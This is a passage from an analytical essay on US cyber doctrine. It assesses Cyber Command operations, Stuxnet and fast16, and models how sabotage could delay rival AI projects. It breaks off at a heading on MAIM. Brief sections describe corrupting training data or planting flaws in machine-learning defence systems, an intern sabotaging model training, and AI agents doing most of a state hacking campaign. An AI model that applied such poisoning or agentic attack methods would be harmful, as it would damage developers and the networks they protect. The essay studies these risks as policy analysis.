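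The evidence becomes harder to collect with each step. A security company can detect within minutes that a server has stopped responding, but outsiders rarely know how a foreign intelligence service assigns its staff, and confirming a decline in attacks would take years.

Jun (2022), in *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy*, argues that pressure pushes adversaries towards defence only under some conditions. Hackers often hold back to avoid detection. The Russians who tampered with software from the company SolarWinds, for instance, probably chose not to enter most of the systems open to them. If hackers expect to lose their access soon, caution gains them little, and they may grab whatever they can, release untested code, or let it spread unsupervised. In early 2021, Chinese operators who expected Microsoft to fix a flaw in its Exchange mail servers installed back doors on hundreds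 of thousands of them, which other hackers could then use too. The expected fix caused that rush, but a military operation that shortens an intruder's access could have the same effect.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition*, use a different standard for success. They regard the adversary's costs as a by-product of taking the initiative, and don't expect those costs to change its mind. They would judge the policy by how long intruders stay in American infrastructure, whether the range of American interests they can threaten has narrowed, and whether their attacks have a cumulative strategic effect. By this standard, the policy might be working even if an adversary attacks as often as before. That aim is reasonable, but less than the Command Vision promised.

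### Islamic State's media, 2016

Cyber Command's campaign against Islamic State's propaganda came before the doctrine. But officials including Nakasone later described it as a precursor to their work on the 2018 elections, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The military authorised Operation Glowing Symphony in November 2016 to deny the group the use of the internet. *The New York Times* reported that operators obtained administrators' passwords, locked them out of their accounts and deleted content. Battlefield videos disappeared at first, but the group restored them or moved them to other servers. Documents in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) show that the operation was still going in July 2017.

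The command reviewed its own work after 30 and 120 days. It rated its performance of its tasks "successful overall" and believed it had imposed "time and resource costs" on the group (The Washington Times, 2020). It also claimed a "significant reduction" in the online campaign, according to Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim 'success' in hacking ISIS* (2020). These are the judgements of the people who ran the operation, and heavy redactions make them hard to check. In the 120-day review, the command also warned that without major policy changes it was "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS". Ash Carter, defence secretary at the time, later gave the harsher verdict that the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" (quoted in Buchanan, *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, 2019).

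The best outside evidence comes from Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. Activity rose and fell repeatedly until November 2016, when it dropped sharply and did not recover. The timing matches the operation's, and Martelle calls the correlation intriguing. But Twitter was also closing extremist accounts, and Iraqi forces had begun their offensive to retake Mosul in October, so the operation is one of several plausible causes. In 2026 Rudd told the Senate that Islamic State's capabilities had eroded but that it still spread propaganda and incited attacks online.

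### The Internet Research Agency, 2018

The operation against Russia's Internet Research Agency had the narrower aim of stopping the company from spreading disinformation about the results of the 2018 congressional elections while officials counted the votes. American officials told *The Washington Post* that Cyber Command cut the company's internet access on election day and for about a day afterwards (republished in the Los Angeles Times, 2019). The staff complained to their system administrators. According to Global Voices, sources inside the company told BBC Russian that the Americans had also wiped the servers of its US department.

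This is the clearest public evidence of friction. Cyber Command's messages to Russian operatives, which had begun in October, disturbed some of the company's managers so much that they started an internal investigation into who was leaking information about the staff. Fischerkeller and Harknett think the company probably also had to re-examine its security and work out what else the Americans had seen. But creating friction also takes American staff time. Nakasone's group for countering Russian interference had 75 to 80 people from Cyber Command and the NSA, and nobody has published an estimate of how much Russian staff time they used up.

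It is much less clear that the operation prevented anything. Senator Mike Rounds said that without the command's efforts there "would have been some very serious cyber incursions", but Buchanan points out that any real break-ins would almost certainly have taken place months before election day. He offers three explanations for Russia's relative quiet in 2018. Russia may have planned to use only the Internet Research Agency, and Cyber Command stopped it. It may have planned a broader campaign like that of 2016, and Cyber Command stopped all of it, partly through operations that remain secret. Or it may have decided to do little, because Americans were already divided and the 2020 presidential election mattered more. Public information is not enough to show which explanation is right. US officials judged Russia's messaging campaign in 2018 less aggressive than the one in 2016, which fits the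 last explanation at least as well as the others.

Officials disagreed about whether the effect would last. One defence official was content to "inject a little friction", while another official said that such operations would not persuade a state to give up election interference. Thomas Rid, a scholar of strategy at Johns Hopkins University, expected the effect to be a "pinprick". But the operation needed to work for only about two days, and it apparently did, which suggests that a brief disruption may be enough when a government faces a deadline such as an election.

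### TrickBot, 2020

TrickBot, the criminal network of hijacked computers, was a harder target because its operators could take their time rebuilding it. Cyber Command reportedly wanted to keep anyone from using it to spread ransomware in the weeks before the presidential election. *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney, 2020) notes that the press report mentioned no specific intelligence of such a plan, so it is unclear whether the operation prevented a disaster.

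Somebody sent TrickBot's machines a false server address on 22 September and again on 1 October. Somebody also flooded the criminals' records with apparently fake victims, perhaps to hide the real ones. Intel 471, a security company monitoring the network through simulated infected computers, reported in *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) that the first disruption began early in the morning and that the control servers were sending correct instructions again later that day. The company thought the criminals had probably lost several thousand machines. On 12 October, Microsoft announced that it had taken legal action against some of the control servers, but Intel 471 still found 19 working servers that day and no significant damage to the network.

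CrowdStrike, another security company, counted almost 10,000 downloads of the false instructions. That is about 1 percent of a network of a million computers, though many of those may no longer have been active. CrowdStrike concluded that the operation had a definite effect but was a "short-term setback", as TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* reported. The four officials quoted in *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (Schneier, 2020) had expected only to distract the network's operators for a while, not to destroy the network permanently.

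Chesney makes the best case for the operation, suggesting that it may have been the start of a long campaign. By restoring their control over the machines, the criminals might also restore Cyber Command's ability to hijack that control, and repeated disruptions would then keep consuming their time. But if a network recovers in a day, keeping it offline half the time means disrupting it every two days and finding a way back in each time. Intel 471 thought that serious disruption would require both removing the malware from large numbers of victims' computers and acting against the servers and the people running them. Even then, it expected the criminals to rebuild with new infections.

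### Hunt forward missions

The command publishes more figures about hunt forward missions than about its other operations. In 2018 it sent teams to Montenegro, Macedonia and Ukraine, where they obtained unfamiliar malware that private researchers traced to Russian military intelligence. By April 2026 it had made more than a hundred such deployments, according to Rudd, who told the Senate that they limited adversaries' freedom of manoeuvre around the world.

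The figures are evidence that the programme has grown and that governments want it, but they don't include how many intruders the teams found, how many the hosts removed, or how many were back six months later. Hunting probably has longer-lasting effects than an operation like the one against TrickBot, because a host that fixes a vulnerability stays protected against that method until something changes. The command could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the rate at which intruders return, even without naming the countries.

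### Operations in 2025 and 2026

C4ISRNET's *Two years in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations* (2019) counted at least three apparent operations in the doctrine's first two years. Officials have since become more willing to talk, but mostly about cyber operations that supported conventional forces, as in the capture of Maduro and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. In September 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said cyber intelligence had enabled special operations forces to find and seize Maduro (Otto, 2026, *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). Rudd said his command had also helped strengthen the cyber defences of Israel and other partners in the Middle East.

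These operations may have been very useful, but they are not evidence for the friction argument. An operation to find a fugitive or blind a radar only has to work once, after which soldiers or aircraft complete the mission. The wider military campaign may even lead to more cyberattacks on the United States. CFR wrote in March 2026 that hackers aligned with the Iranian state had reportedly broken into American critical infrastructure since the start of the war with Iran.

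In the most prominent recent case of standing disruption, in August 2026, the FBI disabled a set of tools that a China-linked group had used against NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the Department of Energy and other federal bodies (DiMolfetta 2026, *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*). The seizure deprived the group of all its tools, but those tools had already let attackers funded by the Chinese government enter highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years (Kapko 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). The group had therefore been operating for as long as persistent engagement has existed.

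In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* that a new FBI strategy calls for more frequent disruption. Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command was countering China's attempts to embed itself in American infrastructure, and helping the FBI and the Treasury disrupt ransomware and cryptocurrency theft. He described no specific operation of this kind and gave no results.

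### The record after eight years

Healey and Snyder argue that real success should mean fewer or less severe attacks by states. After eight years, they see no obvious reduction and no sharp change in the trend, and they think the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. They accept that the command may have secretly stopped particular campaigns, but complain that its reports to Congress list dozens of activities and no case in which an adversary backed down. They compare a string of tactical successes to covering fire, which suppresses an enemy for a while.

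The persistence theorists reject this test. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they say success means keeping hostile activity from having strategic consequences, not altering an adversary's decision to act. Their list of successes includes the disruption of Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections, the operation against TrickBot, and a joint effort with the FBI against the ransomware gang REvil. They also count the FBI's removal of malware from victims' machines. The FBI deleted Chinese back doors from hundreds of servers after the Exchange intrusions, and in another case it removed Russian malware from thousands of devices and closed the ports the attackers were using.

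TrickBot recovered quickly, so it is an odd choice for this list. The FBI's removals are more impressive because they took away access that the attackers could not get back just by renting a new server. But they are closer to ordinary repair work than to a contest with foreign hackers on foreign networks.

The record is disappointing even by the theorists' own measures. Fischerkeller and Harknett asked whether an adversary's presence in American infrastructure was fleeting or enduring. Ferren and colleagues describe Chinese hackers maintaining dormant access to the systems behind American water, energy, transport and telecommunications, which is an enduring presence. The theorists also wanted to prevent strategic gains, and their leading example was North Korea's use of stolen money to build missiles. Rudd said in 2026 that North Korea was still stealing cryptocurrency to support its nuclear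 and missile programmes.

Cyber Command's leaders had answered some of this in advance. Nakasone and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote in 2020 that one-off operations were unlikely to defeat adversaries, according to FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad*. They described cyber operations as a complement to diplomacy, sanctions and law enforcement, said they were "not silver bullets", and argued that inaction also has risks. This is fair, and a few thousand people can't reasonably be expected to end foreign hacking. But if the command expects each operation to have only a small effect, it needs a way to tell whether the effects add up.

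### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how many attacks the United States would have suffered without the doctrine. If serious attacks rose from 100 a year to 130, for example, the doctrine would have prevented 30 a year if the total would otherwise have reached 160, but provoked 20 if it would otherwise have reached only 110. Healey and Snyder's finding therefore doesn't prove that the doctrine has failed, but it counts against the promise of a visible decline and leaves supporters without the evidence they would most like to have.

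The doctrine came with no stated criteria for failure, so Healey and a colleague proposed some. Healey and Jenkins (2019), in *Rough and Ready*, suggested three ways to keep score:

- **Count every significant incident.** The government already rates incidents on a five-level scale and calls those at level three or above significant. Officials could include secret incidents and compare the trend with secret American operations, but the results might remain classified.
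- **Count the incidents that the policy was meant to stop.** John Bolton, then national security adviser, named the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management as an example. Analysts would define what makes an incident similar, then count such incidents before and after 2018.
- **Follow one adversary pursuing one goal.** This takes more work but relates the result to a particular policy. Chinese hacking after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi was their example.

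They argued that a rise in incidents like the personnel theft would be stronger evidence that the policy was failing than a fall would be that it was working, because a fall could have many causes. But supporters had promised an unusually large effect, so anything short of a sharp decline would put the policy "in trouble". There is a good case for counting SolarWinds, the Exchange intrusions and Salt Typhoon (China's espionage inside American telephone companies) as such incidents, and all three came to light after 2018.

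Healey and Jenkins acknowledged that such counts would be rough. Victims may discover an intrusion years later, and new technology can change the number of attacks whatever the military does. The most dangerous incidents are also rare, so their yearly counts vary a lot by chance. If they occur independently at a constant average rate of four a year, about 24 percent of years will have two or fewer. A one-year drop by half would therefore be very weak evidence that the underlying rate had fallen.

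Healey later assembled figures from security companies in OODA Loop's *Countering Adversaries and How to Count It*, which is about as close as the public debate has come to a quantitative test. Several figures suggest attackers are working harder. Organisations took more than 400 days to detect and remove intruders in 2011 and now take roughly a dozen. Previously unknown flaws, which are expensive to find or buy, made up about 62 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2020 and 70 percent in 2023. Attackers took an average of five days to begin exploiting newly published flaws in 2023, down from 63 in 2018.

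Harm from cyber incidents has grown despite the disruption. Since 2008, the number of incidents companies report each quarter has grown to 6.5 times its earlier level, and the median loss per incident to 15.2 times, according to the research company Cyentia. Healey suggests that pressure may eliminate the weakest attackers and leave fewer but more dangerous ones.

These figures support the second step of the friction argument, that attackers have to put in more effort, but cast doubt on the last step, that they do less damage as a result. They are not a test of Cyber Command's effect, because they mix criminals with states and several of the trends began long before 2018. Better security products and faster software updates could explain most of the extra effort. The drop from 63 days to five may not be a sign of pressure, since attackers may just have become faster.

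A better test would compare groups that Cyber Command disrupted with similar groups that it left alone, before and after each operation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the command presumably chooses the most active groups, which might have slowed down or sped up anyway. Only the government knows which groups the command disrupted and which it left alone. Lawfare's *Cost Imposition Is the Point* argues that someone outside the organisation that launches the operations should help define success and assess the results. That seems right, particularly since the command assessed its own work in the reviews of Glowing Symphony.

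### The fall in Chinese commercial theft

One of the steepest known declines in hostile cyber activity followed political pressure rather than military operations. In 2013 Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, said publicly that Chinese theft of intellectual property was now being discussed "with China at all levels of our governments". The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. Xi visited Washington the following month, and the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, though the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

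Healey and Snyder's evidence for the decline comes from the security company FireEye and two former officials, Rob Joyce of the NSA and John Carlin of the Justice Department. Unlike persistent engagement, the US pressure on China involved a specific demand and the threat of a specific penalty, which China could avoid by complying. This was compellence, and it did not require China to stop all its hacking.

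The cause of the decline is still disputed. FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It pointed to American action and the public exposure of Chinese hackers, but also to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the remaining work may have passed to more skilled operators who were harder to detect, in which case the real decline was smaller than it looked. The improvement did not last. By late 2018 Joyce was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

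This case also lacks a comparison, because nobody knows what China would have done without the pressure. But several observers saw a large decline around the time of the pressure, and nobody has shown anything similar for persistent engagement. The pressure also began before the decline, so the timing does not rule it out as a cause. American governments have not consistently applied such pressure since. According to CFR, the second Trump administration paused planned sanctions on China after the Salt Typhoon intrusions to protect trade negotiations.

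## What cyber operations can do to a weapons or AI programme

Foreign hackers are a difficult target for Cyber Command because there are many groups and they rebuild quickly. A programme to enrich uranium or train a large AI system may be easier to disrupt, since it depends on particular machines and people. Each month of delay also benefits a rival. The main precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

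### Stuxnet's aim and its disputed results

Iran's Natanz plant had thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. President George W. Bush disliked both obvious options, which were to support an Israeli air strike or to keep negotiating while Iran expanded the plant. Aanonsen (2025) recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that Bush told his staff he needed a third option, and that U.S. Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation.

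According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the attackers wanted to damage the plant gradually rather than destroy it at once, and to keep the engineers from finding the cause, so that Iran would lose time and return to negotiations. A Dutch mole installed the malware in the autumn of 2007. One of its attack routines sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them down for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and started again. The malware also disabled warnings and showed the operators old recordings of normal readings, and the plant's managers blamed human error.

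Outsiders have had to infer Stuxnet's damage from reports by international inspectors, who regularly counted the centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. They thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause but weren't sure. Even without sabotage, 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges could fail in a year, or about 220 every three months. Badly made parts might account for the rest, although it would be odd for them to last so long and then fail together. The inspectors also didn't know whether the plant used the makes of equipment that Stuxnet targeted.

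Natanz also produced enriched uranium faster in those same months, though still far below its design capacity. In a follow-up report, covered in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the three researchers called the effect of the attack "significant". But they also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had not even delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The damage may have mattered more later, since they thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage. On those figures, replacing another 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of the remaining materials.

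Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from two years to no time at all. US officials claimed that the attack set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran.

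These judgements differ partly because people measure different things, such as broken machines, kilograms of uranium or the time Iran would need to build a bomb. They also have to guess how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage. A two-year delay seems too high an estimate for a plant whose output was rising, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded very quickly.

Stuxnet eventually spread beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Iran could then repair the weaknesses that the attackers had used, which Barzashka argued would otherwise have stayed hidden. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reported her finding that Iran had more centrifuges after the discovery than before it. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in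 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Negotiations produced an interim agreement in November 2013, but by then Iran had almost ten times as much uranium to bargain with as in 2008.

The discovery of Stuxnet may also have done harm that the inspectors couldn't count, since Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. But some scholars think Stuxnet prompted Iran to build up its cyber forces, which by 2012 were using malware to wipe data.

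Later attacks on Natanz were more violent. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes officials' conflicting accounts of what caused explosions there in 2021, and nobody has publicly shown that hackers were responsible. In June 2025 Israel and the United States, which had used Stuxnet as an alternative to an air strike, bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* concluded that the strikes had set the programme back significantly.

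### False results for bomb designers

A second case became public in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a piece of malware from about 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* explained its purpose a month later. Engineers who design nuclear weapons use software to simulate whether conventional explosives will compress the uranium enough to start a chain reaction. When a simulation approached that point, fast16 replaced the true pressures with lower ones, so a good design could look like a failure. The malware also copied itself to other computers on the network, so an engineer who tried another machine would get the same wrong answer.

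The physicist David Albright, who helped interpret the code, thinks the target was Iran but can't rule out North Korea or Syria. Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote the code, including a reference to fast16 in a leaked NSA tool.

Fast16 seems to have been a long campaign. Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers followed their victims' updates for years. They apparently added code for an older version after code for a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older version because they suspected the newer one was causing their problems, and the attackers then sabotaged the older version too.

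Nobody has shown how much time the victims lost. Symantec thinks experts might have noticed inconsistencies in the altered figures. It is also unclear how much work there was to delay. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence believed Iran had revived it in 2005.

### Speed, intensity and control

Both pieces of malware worked slowly and in secret. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that covert cyber operations usually face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation causes an effect after it starts. Intensity depends on how many targets are affected and how badly. Control covers both the system the attacker has entered and what happens next.

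An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. Attacking more machines makes it more likely that an owner will notice, and discovery usually ends the operation. Greater control requires longer preparation and often fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to change the balance of power.

Two Russian operations against Ukraine in 2017 illustrate the trade-off. Hackers developed NotPetya in six months. It spread automatically and did enormous damage far beyond Ukraine. They spent twelve months on BadRabbit, which used much of the same code but needed victims to install it by hand and encrypted their data reversibly. It affected about 200 targets and had no lasting consequences. Maschmeyer sees this as gaining control but losing speed and intensity. Control was still far from perfect, since 65 percent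 of the victims were in Russia.

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from five operations by one state against a weaker neighbour. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepts the trade-offs Maschmeyer describes but points out that bomber commanders in the Second World War faced similar ones, so they are not peculiar to hacking. He adds secrecy as a fourth consideration. He also objects that Maschmeyer judges operations one at a time and may miss their combined effect. This objection matters most for sabotage, because the people behind Stuxnet were counting on many small losses.

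Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), argues that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Stuxnet's goal was important but not very urgent. Bahrami and colleagues note that the attackers did not need to break particular centrifuges on a particular day. They could spend two years preparing, from registering the first control servers in November 2005 to installing the malware in 2007, because Iran kept using the same type of centrifuge. In two years, an AI developer may replace its models, much of its software and many of its chips. A government that fears an AI system due next year has a goal that is both important and urgent.

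Fischerkeller and Harknett attribute the mildness of most cyber conflict to agreed competition, but Maschmeyer thinks the trilemma is the more likely cause. If he is right, pressure from persistent engagement could lead rivals to accept less control in return for more damage.

### Why sabotage delays a project without stopping it

Suppose that B's project needs 24 months of work. A attempts sabotage once a quarter, and each success delays B by two months. If half the attempts succeed, B loses an average of one month per quarter. It completes two months of work every three months, so the project takes 36 months. If B improves its defences and only 20 percent of attempts succeed, it loses an average of 0.4 months per quarter and finishes in about 28 months.

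In general, let W be the months of work, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, L the months lost to each success, and I the months between attempts. The expected time is then roughly:

T = W / (1 − p × L / I)

With 24 months of work and one attempt a quarter, the project takes this many months:

| Success rate | Each success costs half a month | Each success costs 2 months | Each success costs 4 months |
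| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25 | 28 | 33 |
| 50% | 26 | 36 | 72 |
| 100% | 29 | 72 | Never finishes |

A stops the project only if it destroys work at least as fast as B completes it, so p × L must be at least as large as I. Even if every attempt succeeds, B still makes one month of progress each quarter if it loses two months of work in that time. B can also shorten the delay without making its network harder to enter, by limiting the damage from each successful attempt, for example with better backups.

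These are averages, and at a 50 percent success rate, the project could easily finish five months earlier or later by chance. The success rate will probably also change. If A succeeds half the time for a year, and B then discovers the campaign and cuts the rate to 20 percent, the project takes about 30 months.

Whether a delay matters depends on who else is working on the same thing. Suppose A needs 30 months to finish its own system and B needs 24. If A's sabotage succeeds half the time, B is delayed to month 36 and A finishes first. At a 20 percent success rate, B still finishes first. B may also retaliate. If both sides succeed half the time, A needs 45 months and B needs 36, so B again finishes before A. A third state that nobody attacked would beat them both if it needed only 35 months.

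### What makes AI projects exposed or robust

MAIM assumes that states can sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily, and some features of these projects support that assumption. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Developers put many of these in a few large data centres, where the chips share power, cooling and software, so an attacker needs access to only a few places.

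Sabotage may also be hard to tell from ordinary faults. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults interrupted the training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Most of the interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers who see several failures a day are unlikely to suspect sabotage each time.

But Meta still spent more than 90 percent of that period on useful training. Developers expect failures, so they regularly save copies of the model and restart from the latest one. If a developer saves every hour, a crash sets it back half an hour on average, plus the time it takes to restart. The developer may also have spare chips or be able to move the work to another data centre. An attacker who only causes crashes will therefore find it hard to delay training by two months with each successful attack.

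Quiet corruption could set a programme back much further. If someone alters the training data or the calculations without anyone noticing, the saved copies will contain the damage too, and the developer may have to return to a copy from before the intrusion. The loss depends mainly on how long the damage stays hidden. Developers test their models during training, so they should find a large fault fairly soon. A subtle one may last longer but do less harm, which fits Maschmeyer's trade-off between intensity and secrecy. Repeating important tests on separate machines, with separately maintained software, would help expose the kind of deception used in fast16.

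In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2016) analysed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and found that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks. An AI project consists largely of information, so it may be easier to damage than a centrifuge plant, but it may also be easier to repair. Each broken centrifuge used up some of Iran's scarce materials, whereas a spoiled training run leaves the chips intact.

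Malware also can't delete what people know. A research team that loses a model still remembers which methods worked, and may build a better one the second time. Other developers, some in the same country, may be only a few months behind. If A wants to hold back B's leading company, it may have to attack the next two as well.

### Whether sabotage can deny a rival advanced AI

Sceptics can point out that Stuxnet's attackers had much better conditions than an attacker of AI projects would have. The United States and Israel were much stronger than Iran in cyberspace, had years to prepare, and faced a plant that depended on scarce parts, but Iran still kept enriching uranium. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that attacking is harder than many people assumed. China and the United States would each lack much of that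 advantage in a campaign against the other.

An attack also matters less when the target is growing quickly. Maschmeyer expects cyber operations to make a difference only between closely matched rivals, neither of which is growing exponentially. AI developers keep adding chips and finding more efficient methods, so they can repeat work lost this year faster next year. If efficiency doubles in a year, for example, a developer can repeat a four-month training run in two months on the same machines.

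The case that sabotage can work relies on the other half of Maschmeyer's condition. If the leading AI powers are closely matched, a few months' delay could decide which gets a dangerous capability first. The developer may also lose more time to its own precautions than to the attack. After finding an intruder, it might have to check months of work, isolate its computers, restrict what its researchers can see and screen its staff again. Sabotage could also add to other pressure, such as chip export limits that would make spare machines harder to find.

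The evidence suggests that sabotage could plausibly delay an AI project by months, which could change the order in which close rivals finish. But to stop a determined state, an attacker would have to keep destroying work as fast as the state replaced it, for years, and no known cyber campaign has come close to doing that.

### Intruders who spy, defend or sabotage

A developer that finds an intruder in its network has to guess why the intruder is there. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines the claim that an attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage. Someone who can secretly read a system has usually done most of the work needed to damage it.

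An intelligence service may also break into a rival's network for defence, to learn which weaknesses the rival plans to exploit and fix them in time. This is a normal way to defend under persistent engagement, but the rival sees only a foreign intruder who has gained control of its machines and is trying to stay hidden.

Wyatt Hoffman, in a study for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that machine learning will make this worse. He considers a future in which networks depend on machine learning to detect and block intruders. Such systems have flaws that let an attacker deceive them, and engineers can't simply patch them as they would ordinary software.

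It is hard to find the right flaw in a system that can't be examined from outside, so an attacker may need to enter the rival's network while the system is still under development, to study it or to plant a flaw. This gives the attacker a reason to break in long before it has decided to attack.

The defender has a similar incentive. Researchers have found that adapting a system to resist one form of deception can make it vulnerable to another, and no known defence works against every form. A defender that can't prepare for everything will want to know exactly what its rival has prepared, and the best way to find out may be to enter the rival's network. The rival may regard this intrusion as more threatening than an ordinary one, whatever its motive, because it could expose how the rival's defences work.

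Hoffman presents this as a speculative forecast, and it concerns only systems that defend networks. But the reasoning extends to AI developers whose models guard a country's networks or help its hackers. Rivals would want to get into such a developer's network while the model was still in training. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, adds that as armed forces use AI more widely, rivals will have more reason to hack it in order to affect events outside cyberspace. Governments could reduce the danger by telling each other what their intrusions are for, as Hoffman recommends, but a saboteur would also claim that its intrusion was purely defensive.

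### AI hacking agents

AI agents are reducing the skilled labour that hacking requires. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign, probably run by a Chinese state group, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. By November 2026, Google had reported that hackers used an AI tool in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

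Bahrami and colleagues argue that this loosens Maschmeyer's trilemma. They think cyber operations have been slow and limited mainly because people had to choose the targets, write the code and run each campaign. If machines do this work, an attacker can act faster and against more targets without hiring more experts. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, and argue that reversible damage becomes permanent in practice if attacks come faster than repairs. Several of them work for companies that develop AI security products, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their arithmetic is sound.

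In the earlier example, suppose AI agents let A attack every month instead of every quarter. If 20 percent of attacks succeed and each success sets B back two months, B's project takes 40 months instead of 28. If 50 percent succeed, B loses an average of one month of work every month and never finishes. But if B uses its own AI systems to detect damage sooner, and each success sets B back only half a month, monthly attacks with a 20 percent success rate delay the project by less than three months.

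The formula probably exaggerates the effect of frequent attacks, because it treats them as independent. If twelve attempts a year use the same hidden access, B can end them all by finding it once. More frequent attempts also give B more chances to detect them. And AI agents can't yet remove every slow step in an attack. The attackers behind Stuxnet first tested the malware in the United States, then needed a person inside the Natanz plant to get it in. Someone attacking a well-isolated AI laboratory might similarly have to recruit an employee or learn in detail how the laboratory works.

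Defenders are also gaining from AI. A SentinelOne researcher found fast16 in 2019 but could not work out what it did until, years later, he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Lohn reviewed the arguments over whether AI will favour attack or defence and found no single answer. If Ferren and colleagues are right about how fast AI models can exploit flaws, attackers have the advantage for now. How long that advantage lasts may depend on how quickly organisations install the patches that AI helps them write.

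### Known operations against AI developers

The known cases involving foreign states concern theft. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malware to its employees, and that its security systems had blocked the emails. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had copied the files as an employee, so the theft did not require hacking.

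As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a state sabotaging an AI developer. In the nearest known case, the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial products, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case shows that someone with the right access can disrupt training, but a foreign hacker would first have to obtain the access the intern already had.

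The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no state has tried. A saboteur would want the developer to blame faulty hardware or its own mistakes, and a developer that discovered the sabotage might not want to tell its investors. Stuxnet ran for almost three years before anyone identified it, and fast16 was about 20 years old when researchers publicly explained what it did.

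## Whether sabotaging AI projects is deterrence, prevention or persistent competition

No case of AI project sabotage is known, so the debate over how to classify it is about proposals and forecasts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls it deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

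### MAIM's premises and its ladder

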